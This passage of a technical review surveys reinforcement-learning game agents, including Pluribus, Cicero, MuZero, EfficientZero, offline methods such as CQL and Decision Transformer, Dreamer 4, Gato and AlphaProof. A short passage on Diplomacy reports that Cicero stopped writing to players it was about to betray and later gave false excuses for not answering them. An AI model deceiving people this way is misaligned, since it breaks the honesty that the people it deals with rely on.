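Extra rewards for intermediate progress still made learning faster. In a smaller experiment, agents trained with these rewards led those trained without them by 150 Elo points after one day and 90 after two, so the rewards may mainly save training time. Generals.io is also much simpler than StarCraft II, so success there does not mean that AlphaStar's league was unnecessary.

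Smaller games provide similar evidence. Straka and colleagues report that Rudolph and colleagues tested general policy-gradient methods on standard benchmarks and found that, when well tuned, they matched or beat specialised algorithms based on game theory. Researchers had long assumed that the specialised algorithms would clearly win when information is hidden, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*.

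### Beyond two-player zero-sum games

The guarantees for CFR, ReBeL and Student of Games apply only to two-player zero-sum games. In those games, each player can choose an equilibrium strategy independently, because any combination of the two players' equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium. This fails in other games. When two drivers approach each other, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy can also lose if two opponents cooperate, or if one player's mistakes benefit another.

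Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. Brown and colleagues explain that it first computed several blueprint strategies without search. During play, it searched a few moves ahead and assumed that each player could then choose any of the blueprints for the rest of the hand, so it did not rely on opponents playing in one fixed way. Its success is experimental evidence that such methods can work with more than two players, at least in a game whose rules forbid collusion.

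Cooperation is central to Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Schmid and colleagues note that an earlier agent, DORA, trained without human data and reached human level in a two-player version without messages. The full game also requires agents to make agreements with people in ordinary language, and self-play does not reward an agent for using words as people do. Meta's Cicero (2022) therefore learned from human games and conversations as well as through reinforcement learning, and reached human level.

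Cicero's messages generally matched its plans, but a filter blocked messages that would hurt its position. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero often stopped writing to players it was about to betray. It sometimes apologised afterwards for not seeing their messages in time, presumably because people in its training data often gave that excuse.

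Sokota and colleagues also applied Ataraxos's method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. It set new records with two to five players, averaging between 24.4 and 24.9 points out of 25. But all the players in these tests were copies of Ataraxos that already shared the same conventions, so the scores don't measure how well it plays with people.

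## MuZero and planning with a learned model, from 2019

AlphaZero needs the rules of its game to search. It uses them to work out the position after each move it considers, list the legal moves there and recognise when the game is over. Most real problems come without such rules. Researchers had tried to learn a model of Atari games instead, often by predicting whole screens, but agents that planned with these models scored far below the best model-free ones. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, which learns to predict only what its search needs.

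### Three learned functions

MuZero keeps AlphaZero's search and self-play loop, with small changes, and replaces the rules with three functions, all neural networks:

- The representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
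- The prediction function estimates move probabilities and a value from a hidden state: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

The superscript is the number of imagined steps. Suppose the agent is playing Ms. Pac-Man. The representation function encodes the last 32 screens and actions as s⁰. The search tries "left", and the dynamics function predicts a reward of 10 and a hidden state s¹. From s¹ the search tries "up" for the first time, and the dynamics function predicts no reward and a hidden state s². The prediction function estimates the value of s² as 50 and gives a probability for each action from s², which will guide later simulations. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, the estimated return for going left is 10 + 0.997² × 50 ≈ 59.7. The search averages this into the value of "left" and starts its next simulation from s⁰.

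MuZero runs 50 simulations in Atari, or 800 in a board game, then makes a real move, encodes the new observation and searches again. It receives the list of legal moves only for the current position. Deeper in the tree, the search could include illegal moves or continue past the end of the game, but the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur.

To train the three functions, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of play, encodes the situation at its start, and feeds the dynamics function the next five actions that the agent really took. Training then reduces the loss

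l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖², for k from 0 to 5

The three terms in brackets measure the errors in the predicted reward, value and move probabilities. The targets are the real reward *u*, a return *z*, and the proportion π of search visits each move received at that point in the game. In board games *z* is the final result, and in Atari it is the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that.

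MuZero's training loss has no term that compares a hidden state with the actual next screen, so the hidden state can leave out the colour of the walls, or anything else that does not help to predict rewards, values and moves. It also does not have to correspond to any real state of the game.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a theoretical account of why such a model can be enough. A model is value equivalent to the environment if

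E[ r + γ · v(s′) ]

is the same in both, from every state, for every policy in a chosen set and every function *v* in another chosen set.

Suppose an action earns no immediate reward and leads to room B or room C with equal probability. Under the agent's current policy, B is worth 0, C is worth 10 and a third room, D, is worth 5. A model that predicts the action will always lead to D is wrong about what happens, but with a discount of 0.9 it still gives the action the correct value, 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the agent then learns a new policy that earns 20 in room C, the action's true value rises to 9 while the model still gives 4.5, so the model is equivalent to the environment only for the old policy.

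Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and functions to the two sets leaves fewer equivalent models, until only a perfect one remains. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the condition by requiring only that each policy have the same value function in the model as in the environment. Even when the set contains every policy, many models can meet this condition, and planning with any of them gives an optimal policy. In these models, features that never affect the return, such as the background of an image, can behave in any way. But MuZero's loss limits the mismatch between these value functions only for the agent's current policy, so the guarantee of optimal planning does not extend to MuZero.

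### Results in board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and played slightly better in Go, although its networks did less computation for each position in the search. In Go, it also played as well as a program that searched with the real rules when both had ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as the searches in training.

The Atari results, over 57 games, are human-normalised scores. MuZero Reanalyze is a version that reuses its experience more.

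| Agent | Frames per game | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 231% | not given |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero beat R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent, in 42 games. It scored above the human reference in 51 games, but scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall and almost 0 in Venture. A model trained on the agent's own experience cannot learn about rewards the agent has never found, and MuZero had no novelty bonus to help it find them.

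Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero's network on Ms. Pac-Man by Q-learning, without search. It reached the same final score as R2D2, far below MuZero's, so the search provided better training targets as well as better moves. MuZero learned well with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions.

### Variants that lift particular limits

Training targets go out of date as the network improves. Reanalyse searches recorded positions again with the latest network, which gives new targets without new play. This let MuZero Reanalyze draw each recorded state twice on average, compared with 0.1 times in the standard version. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) extended the idea to MuZero Unplugged, which can learn entirely from a fixed set of recordings. The search may not be worth the computation in that setting.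 *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) replaced the search with a single step of look-ahead and scored 43% higher on recorded Atari games. Its method also took 1 hour to reach a score that took MuZero Unplugged 17.8 hours.

Gumbel MuZero is designed for searches with very few simulations, in which the usual search rule may not improve on the network's choice. It adds random noise to the network's move scores and keeps the top few moves as candidates. It then divides the simulations among them in rounds, dropping the worse half after each round. With four candidates and 16 simulations, each move first gets two simulations, and the best two moves then get four more each. According to *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), this approach plays Go strongly with only two or four simulations per move.

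Continuous actions pose a different problem, because a search tree cannot have a branch for every possible torque. In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which samples a small set of candidate actions and searches only among those. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) builds on both this method and Gumbel search.

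The original dynamics function predicts a single next state for each action, so in the three-room example MuZero could get the average value right but could not plan different moves for B and C. Stochastic MuZero therefore splits each step in two. It first predicts the "afterstate" that the action leads to, then the probabilities of the chance events that may follow, such as a dice roll. Stochastic MuZero averaged about 510,000 points in the puzzle game 2048, where a new tile appears at random after every move. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) describes this score as comparable to those of other learning algorithms, some of which can use the game's real rules.

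Outside games, 2022 work cited by He and colleagues applied MuZero to rate control in VP9 video compression, which means deciding how much data to use for each part of a video. The agent learned by competing against its own earlier results.

### EfficientZero: two hours of play

MuZero does poorly with little experience. Its median score was 23% of human level on the Atari 100k test, which allows two hours of play. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) made three changes to MuZero and called the result EfficientZero.

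The first gives the model more to learn from. Rewards, values and move probabilities are only a few numbers per step, and rewards are often 0. EfficientZero therefore also trains the dynamics function so that its predicted hidden state resembles the one the representation function computes from the real next screen. This consistency loss compares hundreds of numbers at each step without requiring the model to generate an image of the screen.

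EfficientZero's second change is to predict the total reward over the next few steps, called the value prefix, instead of a separate reward for each step. This helps because the timing of a reward can be hard to predict. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball but hard to say on which frame the point will be lost.

EfficientZero's third change to MuZero corrects value targets that come from old games. The older the game, the fewer of its recorded rewards the agent uses before switching to the value from a new search with the current policy.

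Ye and colleagues removed each change in turn:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| Without correction of old value targets | 147% | 84% |
| Without the value prefix | 148% | 55% |
| Without the consistency loss | 88% | 34% |
| MuZero | 56% | 23% |

The text of the paper gives EfficientZero a mean of 190% and a median of 116%, but the paper's scores for individual games match the figures in the table. EfficientZero was the first agent to exceed human level on this test by either measure, and its median was above the 96% that DQN reached with 500 times as much play. However, it beat the human reference in only 14 of 26 games, and Breakout contributed 55 points of the 194% mean. The scores came from only three runs, but the gap to MuZero is very large. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the method to continuous control.

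### What the planning contributes

MuZero's success does not show how much of its strength comes from looking ahead. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, limited the search at different stages on eight tasks, including Atari games, box-pushing puzzles, 9×9 Go and simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is an untrained network and 100% is full MuZero:

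| Where the agent uses the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Both, but not in the final test | 90.3% |
| Both, and in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, when it gave the network better targets and better games to learn from. In the final test, search helped strongly only in 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm. Looking two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable results even in Go.

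More planning in the final test did not make up for weaknesses in the networks. Raising the number of simulations to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 percentage points, and even when a perfect simulator replaced the learned model, extra search added only about two points. In a simplified Ms. Pac-Man with unfamiliar mazes, the simulator helped somewhat, but agents still scored far below what they would have if trained on those mazes.

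He and colleagues tested the model itself, using 80 agents trained on Breakout and two simple control tasks. Its reward predictions were accurate one or two steps ahead but became worse with distance, even for the agent's own policy. They were also worse for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to take. In the two control tasks, models saved early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. As with room C in the earlier example, searching longer will not find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

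The researchers then removed the policy network's guidance, so that the search treated all actions alike. This search failed completely in Breakout and in a spacecraft-landing task when it used the learned model, but it worked when it used the real dynamics. The policy network therefore not only saves time but also keeps the search close to familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies.

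That experiment was a harsher test than normal play because it also replaced the value network with random play inside the model. The complete MuZero agent scored substantially higher with search than without it in all three environments. The Go results also show that a learned model can support long searches, at least when the policy and value networks guide them.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues found a similar difference between games by training a decoder to turn hidden states back into images. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards mostly followed the real game even over long sequences. In three Atari games, the decoded images drifted from the real game beyond the five steps used in training, and small moving objects such as the ball became blurred or disappeared. These errors are consistent with MuZero's smaller gains from search in Atari, but they don't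 prove that the model plans badly, since its hidden states don't need to store the picture.

### DreamerV3: a model that reconstructs what it sees

Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains its hidden state to reconstruct the agent's observations. MuZero searches before each move, while DreamerV3 trains its policy on sequences generated by the model and then acts without a tree search. Reconstruction gives the model a detailed training signal even when there is no reward, but it uses some of the network's capacity on details that don't affect the return. According to He and colleagues, the richer signal may help a model generalise when data is scarce, though they did not test this. When Hamrick and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to MuZero, the model became slightly more accurate but the agent behaved much as before. The benefit may therefore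 depend on how the agent uses its model. Dreamer 4 later applied the Dreamer approach to recorded play.

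## Learning from recorded play, from 2020

AlphaGo and AlphaStar both started by imitating human games, then improved by playing millions of games of their own. In many real tasks, such as driving or running a data centre, that kind of practice is slow or dangerous, but recordings of people or older control programs already exist. Researchers first used such recordings to give an agent a head start before it practised. From about 2020, many worked on offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings.

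### Demonstrations before live training

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, gave a DQN a few human games to learn from before it played any of its own. A person played each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times, recording 5,574 to 75,472 steps per game. The agent, DQfD, made 750,000 updates on these recordings alone before it began to play, and it kept them permanently in its replay memory.

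The recordings do not show what follows a move that the person never made, so the network's values for such moves are arbitrary. DQfD therefore adds a loss that keeps them below the value of the person's move:

max over a of [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the person's action, and the margin m is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the person moved left, and the network's values are 3 for left and 2.5 for right. The loss is then (2.5 + 0.8) − 3 = 0.3, and it reaches 0 if the value of right falls to 2.2 while left stays at 3. During live play, DQfD applies this loss only to the recorded steps, so it can find better moves in its own games.

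Over the first million steps, DQfD outscored a similar DQN without demonstrations in 41 of 42 games, and the DQN needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat the human demonstrator's best score in 14 games, while an agent trained only to imitate did not match the demonstrator in any game. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQfD averaged 4,740 points, compared with 3,705 for the best earlier agent, which used an exploration bonus.

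### Video PreTraining: Minecraft from online videos

People have posted huge numbers of gameplay videos online, but a video does not record which keys the player pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, worked around this in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials in a randomly generated world and craft them into tools. They wanted an agent that could make a diamond pickaxe. To do this, a player has to chop wood, then make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. This usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

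The researchers recorded 1,962 hours of play by contractors, including their key presses and mouse movements. They used the recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from the frames before and after it. Inferring an action this way is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. If the view swings left between two frames, the player moved the mouse left, whatever the reason. The model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly in recordings it had not trained on.

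A web search found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video, and filtering out other game modes and footage with logos or faces on screen left about 70,000. The inverse dynamics model labelled this footage with predicted actions, and a network with half a billion weights learned to imitate the labelled play, a method known as behaviour cloning. The resulting agent could chop trees but made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

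Baker and colleagues then trained a smaller version further on videos of the early game, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewarded each new item on the way to the pickaxe. The table gives the share of ten-minute games in which the final agent and human players obtained each item:

| Item | Agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
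| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward, because collecting a single log takes about 60 attack actions in a row, which random play almost never produces. Without a penalty during training for drifting away from the cloned policy, the agent never got beyond crafting tables, probably because it forgot the later skills while practising the earlier ones. Even with the recordings, the agent still practised for 14 billion frames, or about 22 years of play, in the reinforcement-learning stage.

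### Why Q-learning overrates what it has never seen

Q-learning usually fails when trained only on recordings, even though it can learn from other policies' experience. Suppose a car is approaching a bend, and every driver in the recordings brakes. The network correctly values braking at 5. It has no data on accelerating and happens to value it at 8, although the true value is −10. With no immediate reward and a discount of 0.9, the target for the previous step should be 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, but Q-learning takes the highest estimate and gets 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

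An offline agent learns only from recorded play, so if it overestimates the value of accelerating, it can't try it, crash and lower its estimate. This makes overestimation, already a problem for DQN, much worse.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual squared error:

L = α · E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_D) ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a_D) − target)² ]

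Here a_D is the recorded action and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so the penalty is large when another action looks better than the recorded one. In the car example, the penalty is log(e⁵ + e⁸) − 5 = 3.05. Training pushes the value of accelerating down and the value of braking up. The squared error keeps the value of braking near its target, but nothing stops the value of accelerating from falling. Once it falls to 2, the penalty is only 0.05 and the agent prefers to brake.

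Kumar and colleagues proved that conservative Q-learning (CQL) does not overestimate its policy's value if α is large enough and the policy changes slowly. With more data, a smaller α is enough. But CQL can undervalue good actions that are rare in the recordings. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduced this pessimism with multi-step targets, which rely more on the recorded rewards. Their method consistently beat offline methods with one-step targets on the benchmark described next.

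### The D4RL tests

*D4RL* (2020), a set of recordings for simulated robots, mazes and other control tasks, became a common test for offline methods. Its recordings differ in quality. "Medium" data comes from a policy about a third as good as an expert, "medium-expert" data adds expert play, and "replay" data comes from the memory of an agent that was still learning. A score of 100 means performance equal to the expert's.

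The table includes two sets of results for behaviour cloning, because Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, ran it again and got very different scores from the ones that Kumar and colleagues had quoted:

| Task and data | SAC | Cloning, as quoted | Cloning, rerun | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium | 0.9 | 6.6 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| Hopper, medium | 0.8 | 29.0 | 63.9 | 58.0 |
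| Walker, medium-expert | 1.9 | 11.3 | 36.6 | 98.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 1.6 | 111.9 | 79.6 | 111.0 |
| Hopper, replay | 3.5 | 11.8 | 27.6 | 48.6 |

SAC learns these tasks well in live training but learned almost nothing from the recordings. The rerun suggests that CQL was hardly better than cloning on medium data. CQL's advantage is clearer on mixed data, where cloning reproduces the bad play along with the good.

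The maze tasks are a better test of whether an agent can improve on its data, because a four-legged robot has to combine parts of different recorded routes to reach the goal. CQL scored 61 and 54 on two sets of recordings from a medium maze and about 15 on both sets from a large one. Cloning scored 0 on all four. But CQL's gains were small with human recordings of a robot hand, and no method learned to move a ball to a target.

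*D4RL* is still in use. The *Minari* (2026) library includes 31 of its datasets among a total of 338.

### AlphaStar Unplugged

Success on small simulated robots did not carry over to StarCraft II. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, trained agents on 1.4 million games by the top 22% of human players, more than 30 years of play in total. The agents could not practise, and each had to play all three races. The table gives their Elo ratings:

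| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| The game's "very hard" built-in opponent | 1,000 |
| AlphaStar's imitation agent, retrained for all races | 1,171 |
| Behaviour cloning | 1,380 |
| Cloning, then further training on top players' wins | 1,485 |
| Offline actor-critic | 1,548 |
| Imitation with MuZero-style search during play | 1,578 |
| AlphaStar after live training | 2,968 |

Offline Q-learning won no games against the built-in opponent. Several methods designed for offline learning did no better than cloning, though Mathieu and colleagues did not name CQL among them.

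The successful agents first learned to imitate people and to estimate how often people won from each position. They then used those estimates to improve the policy, without estimating the value of the improved policy itself. When the researchers updated the estimates to match the new policy, the agent got better at first and then steadily worse. Using search to produce training targets also failed, because the policy collapsed onto a few overrated actions.

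The best offline agents won 90% to 93% of their games against AlphaStar's earlier imitation agent. Much of that gain came from better-tuned cloning. The top offline agent led the strongest cloned agent by 93 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of games. AlphaStar's live training produced a far larger gain, but it also used several orders of magnitude more computation and a separate network for each race.

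### The Decision Transformer

Chen and colleagues avoided value estimates altogether. Their Decision Transformer uses the same type of network as a language model and treats a recording as a sequence:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Each R is the return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end of the recording. The network learns to predict each action from the sequence so far. To use it, a researcher sets a high target return, say 90. If the first action earns 10 points, the program lowers the target to 80. Training doesn't use bootstrapping, so it doesn't spread inflated value estimates.

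On nine D4RL datasets, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for cloning. On Atari, it trained on 1% of the experience a DQN had collected. In Breakout it scored 268% of the human level, compared with 211% for CQL, but in Q*bert it scored only 15%, compared with 104% for CQL. Some of its success may come from copying the better recordings. Cloning only the best 10% of the Walker medium data scored 78.8, slightly more than the Decision Transformer's 74.0. But a researcher can only find the best percentage by testing agents live, while the Decision Transformer trains on all the data.

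Asking an agent for a high return can lead it to choose badly when luck affects the result. Suppose a safe action always earns 50, while a gamble earns 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every recording with a return of 100 contains the gamble. An agent asked for 100 will therefore gamble and earn 10 on average.

The method also has trouble joining good parts of different recordings. Suppose one recording goes from A to B and then into a dead end, while another goes from C to B and on to the goal. Q-learning can learn from the first recording that A leads to B, and from the second that B is valuable. A Decision Transformer starting at A has no example of a high return from there. It can sometimes succeed anyway. Chen and colleagues trained one on random walks in a small graph, and it found shortest paths when they had it aim for the highest plausible return at each point. Still, the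 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the difficulty of joining recordings the method's central limitation and covers later variants designed to address it.

Both problems may have appeared in StarCraft II. Mathieu and colleagues trained an agent to imitate recorded games, with each game's result as an input. Setting that input to a win when the agent played made no difference, which they blamed on unpredictable opponents and the agent's inability to combine recordings. A win is also weak evidence of skill, since a beginner who beats another beginner is still worse than a professional who loses to another professional.

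### Dreamer 4: diamonds without practice

An offline agent can also practise inside a model learned from the recordings. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) did this in Minecraft with Dreamer 4, using 2,541 hours of the contractors' recordings from Video PreTraining.

Dreamer 4 first learns a world model, a network with 2 billion weights that predicts the next video frames from earlier frames and actions. It then learns to imitate the players and to predict when they complete tasks such as mining iron. Finally, as in DreamerV3, reinforcement learning improves the policy on imagined play, which here begins from recorded situations. A penalty keeps the policy close to the imitated one, so the imagined play stays closer to situations like those in the recordings.

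The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 real games of 60 minutes. The table gives the percentage of games in which it obtained each item:

| Item | VPT, imitation only | Dreamer 4, imitation without subtasks | Dreamer 4, imitation with subtasks | Dreamer 4, after imagined practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 38.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.1 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

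Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings, but it did so in only seven of the 1,000 games. The increase in iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% is stronger evidence that imagined practice helps. The agent also had a hand-written list of 25 steps, such as "mine three iron ore", and the second and third columns show how much these instructions matter. VPT had no such list, so the comparison with it is uneven.

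Hafner and colleagues state that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, but they count all 270,000 hours of video found in VPT's web search. VPT trained on about 70,000 of those hours, which makes the ratio about 28.

Live practice still produced much better results. After its 22 years of practice, VPT found diamonds in almost 20% of games that were only a sixth as long. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every DreamerV3 agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, about 1,400 hours of play, without human data. However, DreamerV3 had an easier interface that let it craft items with single commands, while Dreamer 4 had to assemble them with the mouse.

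The world model's errors limit what an agent can learn in it. The model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. The model was still far more accurate than earlier models of the game. When a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, 14 succeeded, compared with five in the best earlier model.

The world model also needed few recorded key presses. Trained with actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it made predictions 85% to 100% as good, depending on the measure, as with actions for all of them. It could also predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game where its training videos had no key presses, with about 76% to 80% of the benefit of having them. This suggests that ordinary online videos could supply most of the training data for such models, though Hafner and colleagues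 have not yet trained an agent that way.

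## Generalist agents and the move to language models, from 2020

Nearly every agent described so far plays one game. An agent that has mastered Breakout starts again from random weights to learn Pong, and IMPALA's single network for 57 Atari games scored far below separate networks trained for each game. Language models were improving steadily as developers trained larger networks on more varied text. Researchers first applied the same approach to recorded gameplay, and later built game agents from language models.

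### One network for 41 Atari games

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) describes a single network with 200 million weights, trained on recordings of 41 Atari games. The recordings, 100 million steps per game, came from DQNs at every stage of learning, so they include both unskilled and expert play. Like the Decision Transformer, the network predicts the next action from recent screens and a target return.

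A researcher can choose a sensible target by hand for one game, but doing so for 41 is awkward. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict the return as well, then tilted its prediction towards high values. At each step the agent draws a target return R with a probability proportional to

P(R) · exp( 10 · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low) )

where P(R) is the network's own estimate of how likely that return is, and returns run from −20 to 100. Suppose the network considers a return of 60 ten times as likely as 90. The second factor is about 12 times as large for 90 as for 60, so the agent aims for 90 slightly more often. A return that the network considers almost impossible stays unlikely.

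The network's interquartile mean over the 41 games was 126% of human level, compared with 101% for the play it learned from. In 31 games, it beat a similar network trained only to imitate. Agents trained on a single game still did better. The network's scores rose with its size, while conservative Q-learning gained nothing from larger networks. Lee and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per setting, so small differences mean little.

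Five games, including Pong and Space Invaders, were left out of pretraining to test transfer. The network then trained on a million recorded steps of each new game, 1% of what it had for each of the others. Every pretrained method beat conservative Q-learning trained from scratch on the same data, and the Decision Transformer did best in all five games. Experience of other Atari games therefore made a new one quicker to learn, but the experiment did not test whether the network could play a new game without training on it first.

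### Gato

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a network that used one set of 1.2 billion weights for 604 tasks, including playing video games, captioning pictures, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Gato treats all of these as one kind of sequence. Words, button presses and joint torques become whole numbers, with each torque rounded to one of 1,024 levels, and images become rows of small patches. The network learns to predict the next item in the sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word, but only when that item is text or an action.

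Gato learned by imitation, without rewards. Most of its recordings came from specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning, and Reed and colleagues kept the episodes that earned at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained return. In tests, Gato first received part of a successful demonstration to show which task it faced.

Gato scored above 50% in more than 450 tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the specialist 100%. It reached the average human score in 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari reached it in 44, so at this size, training on other tasks as well weakened Gato's Atari play. Reed and colleagues had kept the network small so that it could control a robot in real time.

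They also held out four tasks and gave a smaller version of Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each. Pretraining on all the other data helped most in two tasks without images, swinging up a pole on a cart and a simulated assembly job. Pretraining on only text and pictures made the assembly result worse. For gathering apples in a 3D world, pretraining on other tasks in that world was enough. In the Atari game Boxing, a network that started with random weights did better than all the pretrained ones, including one pretrained on other Atari games.

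The Boxing result is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' finding that pretraining helped on all five of their games. The amount of data may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues had almost 160 billion tokens (the items in the sequence) of Atari play, while Gato had fewer than 2 billion. A single held-out game is also a very small sample.

Gato's clearest success at transfer was in stacking blocks with a robot arm. Its block-stacking training data showed the robot putting only red blocks on blue ones. After training on 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on those demonstrations.

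*RoboCat* (2023) applied Gato's training procedure to 253 tasks on several simulated and real robots. The network then trained further on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of each new real task. For some tasks, it also practised to generate more data for the next round of general training. The Adaptive Agent, also from 2023, was general in a different way, since it learned to adapt within one generated world.

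### Why the laboratories changed course

One explanation is that reinforcement learning from scratch did not produce transferable skills. *SIMA 2* (2025), a paper about a Google DeepMind game agent, notes that the early agents largely failed outside the settings they had trained in. Researchers then relied increasingly on other kinds of training. They first used networks that had learned to recognise objects, then added pretrained representations of words and sentences, and finally trained whole pretrained models to output actions.

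Training environments were another obstacle. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents that mastered Dota 2 and StarCraft II as narrow, expensive to train and dependent on specialised simulators, which few games have. In 2016 OpenAI had tried to provide more varied environments with Universe, a platform of visually complex, mostly two-dimensional games. Universe did not lead to a general agent, and OpenAI's best-known game player, OpenAI Five, came from years of work on one game.

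Moufarek and Bolton, who work on games research at Google DeepMind, emphasise another limit. They say the earlier work had shown that AI could master any game with a clear objective and enough training, but the real world has no scores or rule books. Training on text avoids part of this problem because a language model learns by predicting the next word, so nobody has to design a reward. The web also already contains descriptions of campfires, maps, tools and most other things a player might meet.

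Money is a plausible explanation too. Far more people would buy a language model, which can help them write, program or answer questions, than a StarCraft player. Neither Moufarek and Bolton nor DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, in a second retrospective, *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), gives this reason, but companies are unlikely to give it in accounts of their own research.

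Language models were poor at controlling games, and SIMA 2's tests show that they still were in 2025, so better play can't be why the laboratories switched to them. The laboratories may have wanted models with general knowledge, a product to sell, or both. These motives are hard to separate because general knowledge is much of what customers pay for.

The move to language models was less complete than it looks. According to Hassabis, the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques developed for AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

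### AlphaProof: a language model with AlphaZero's search

Mathematics was a natural place to combine the two approaches. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Proving a theorem then resembles a single-player game in which the position is what remains to be proved, a move is the next step, and the player wins when Lean accepts the proof. But the next step can be almost any expression, so there is no short list of legal moves to search.

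AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, combines language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search. Unlike AlphaZero, which could produce its own practice games, a prover needs statements to prove. According to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary of the paper, a Gemini-based system translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Even a mistranslated problem can be useful practice, because Lean checks a proof against the statement as written.

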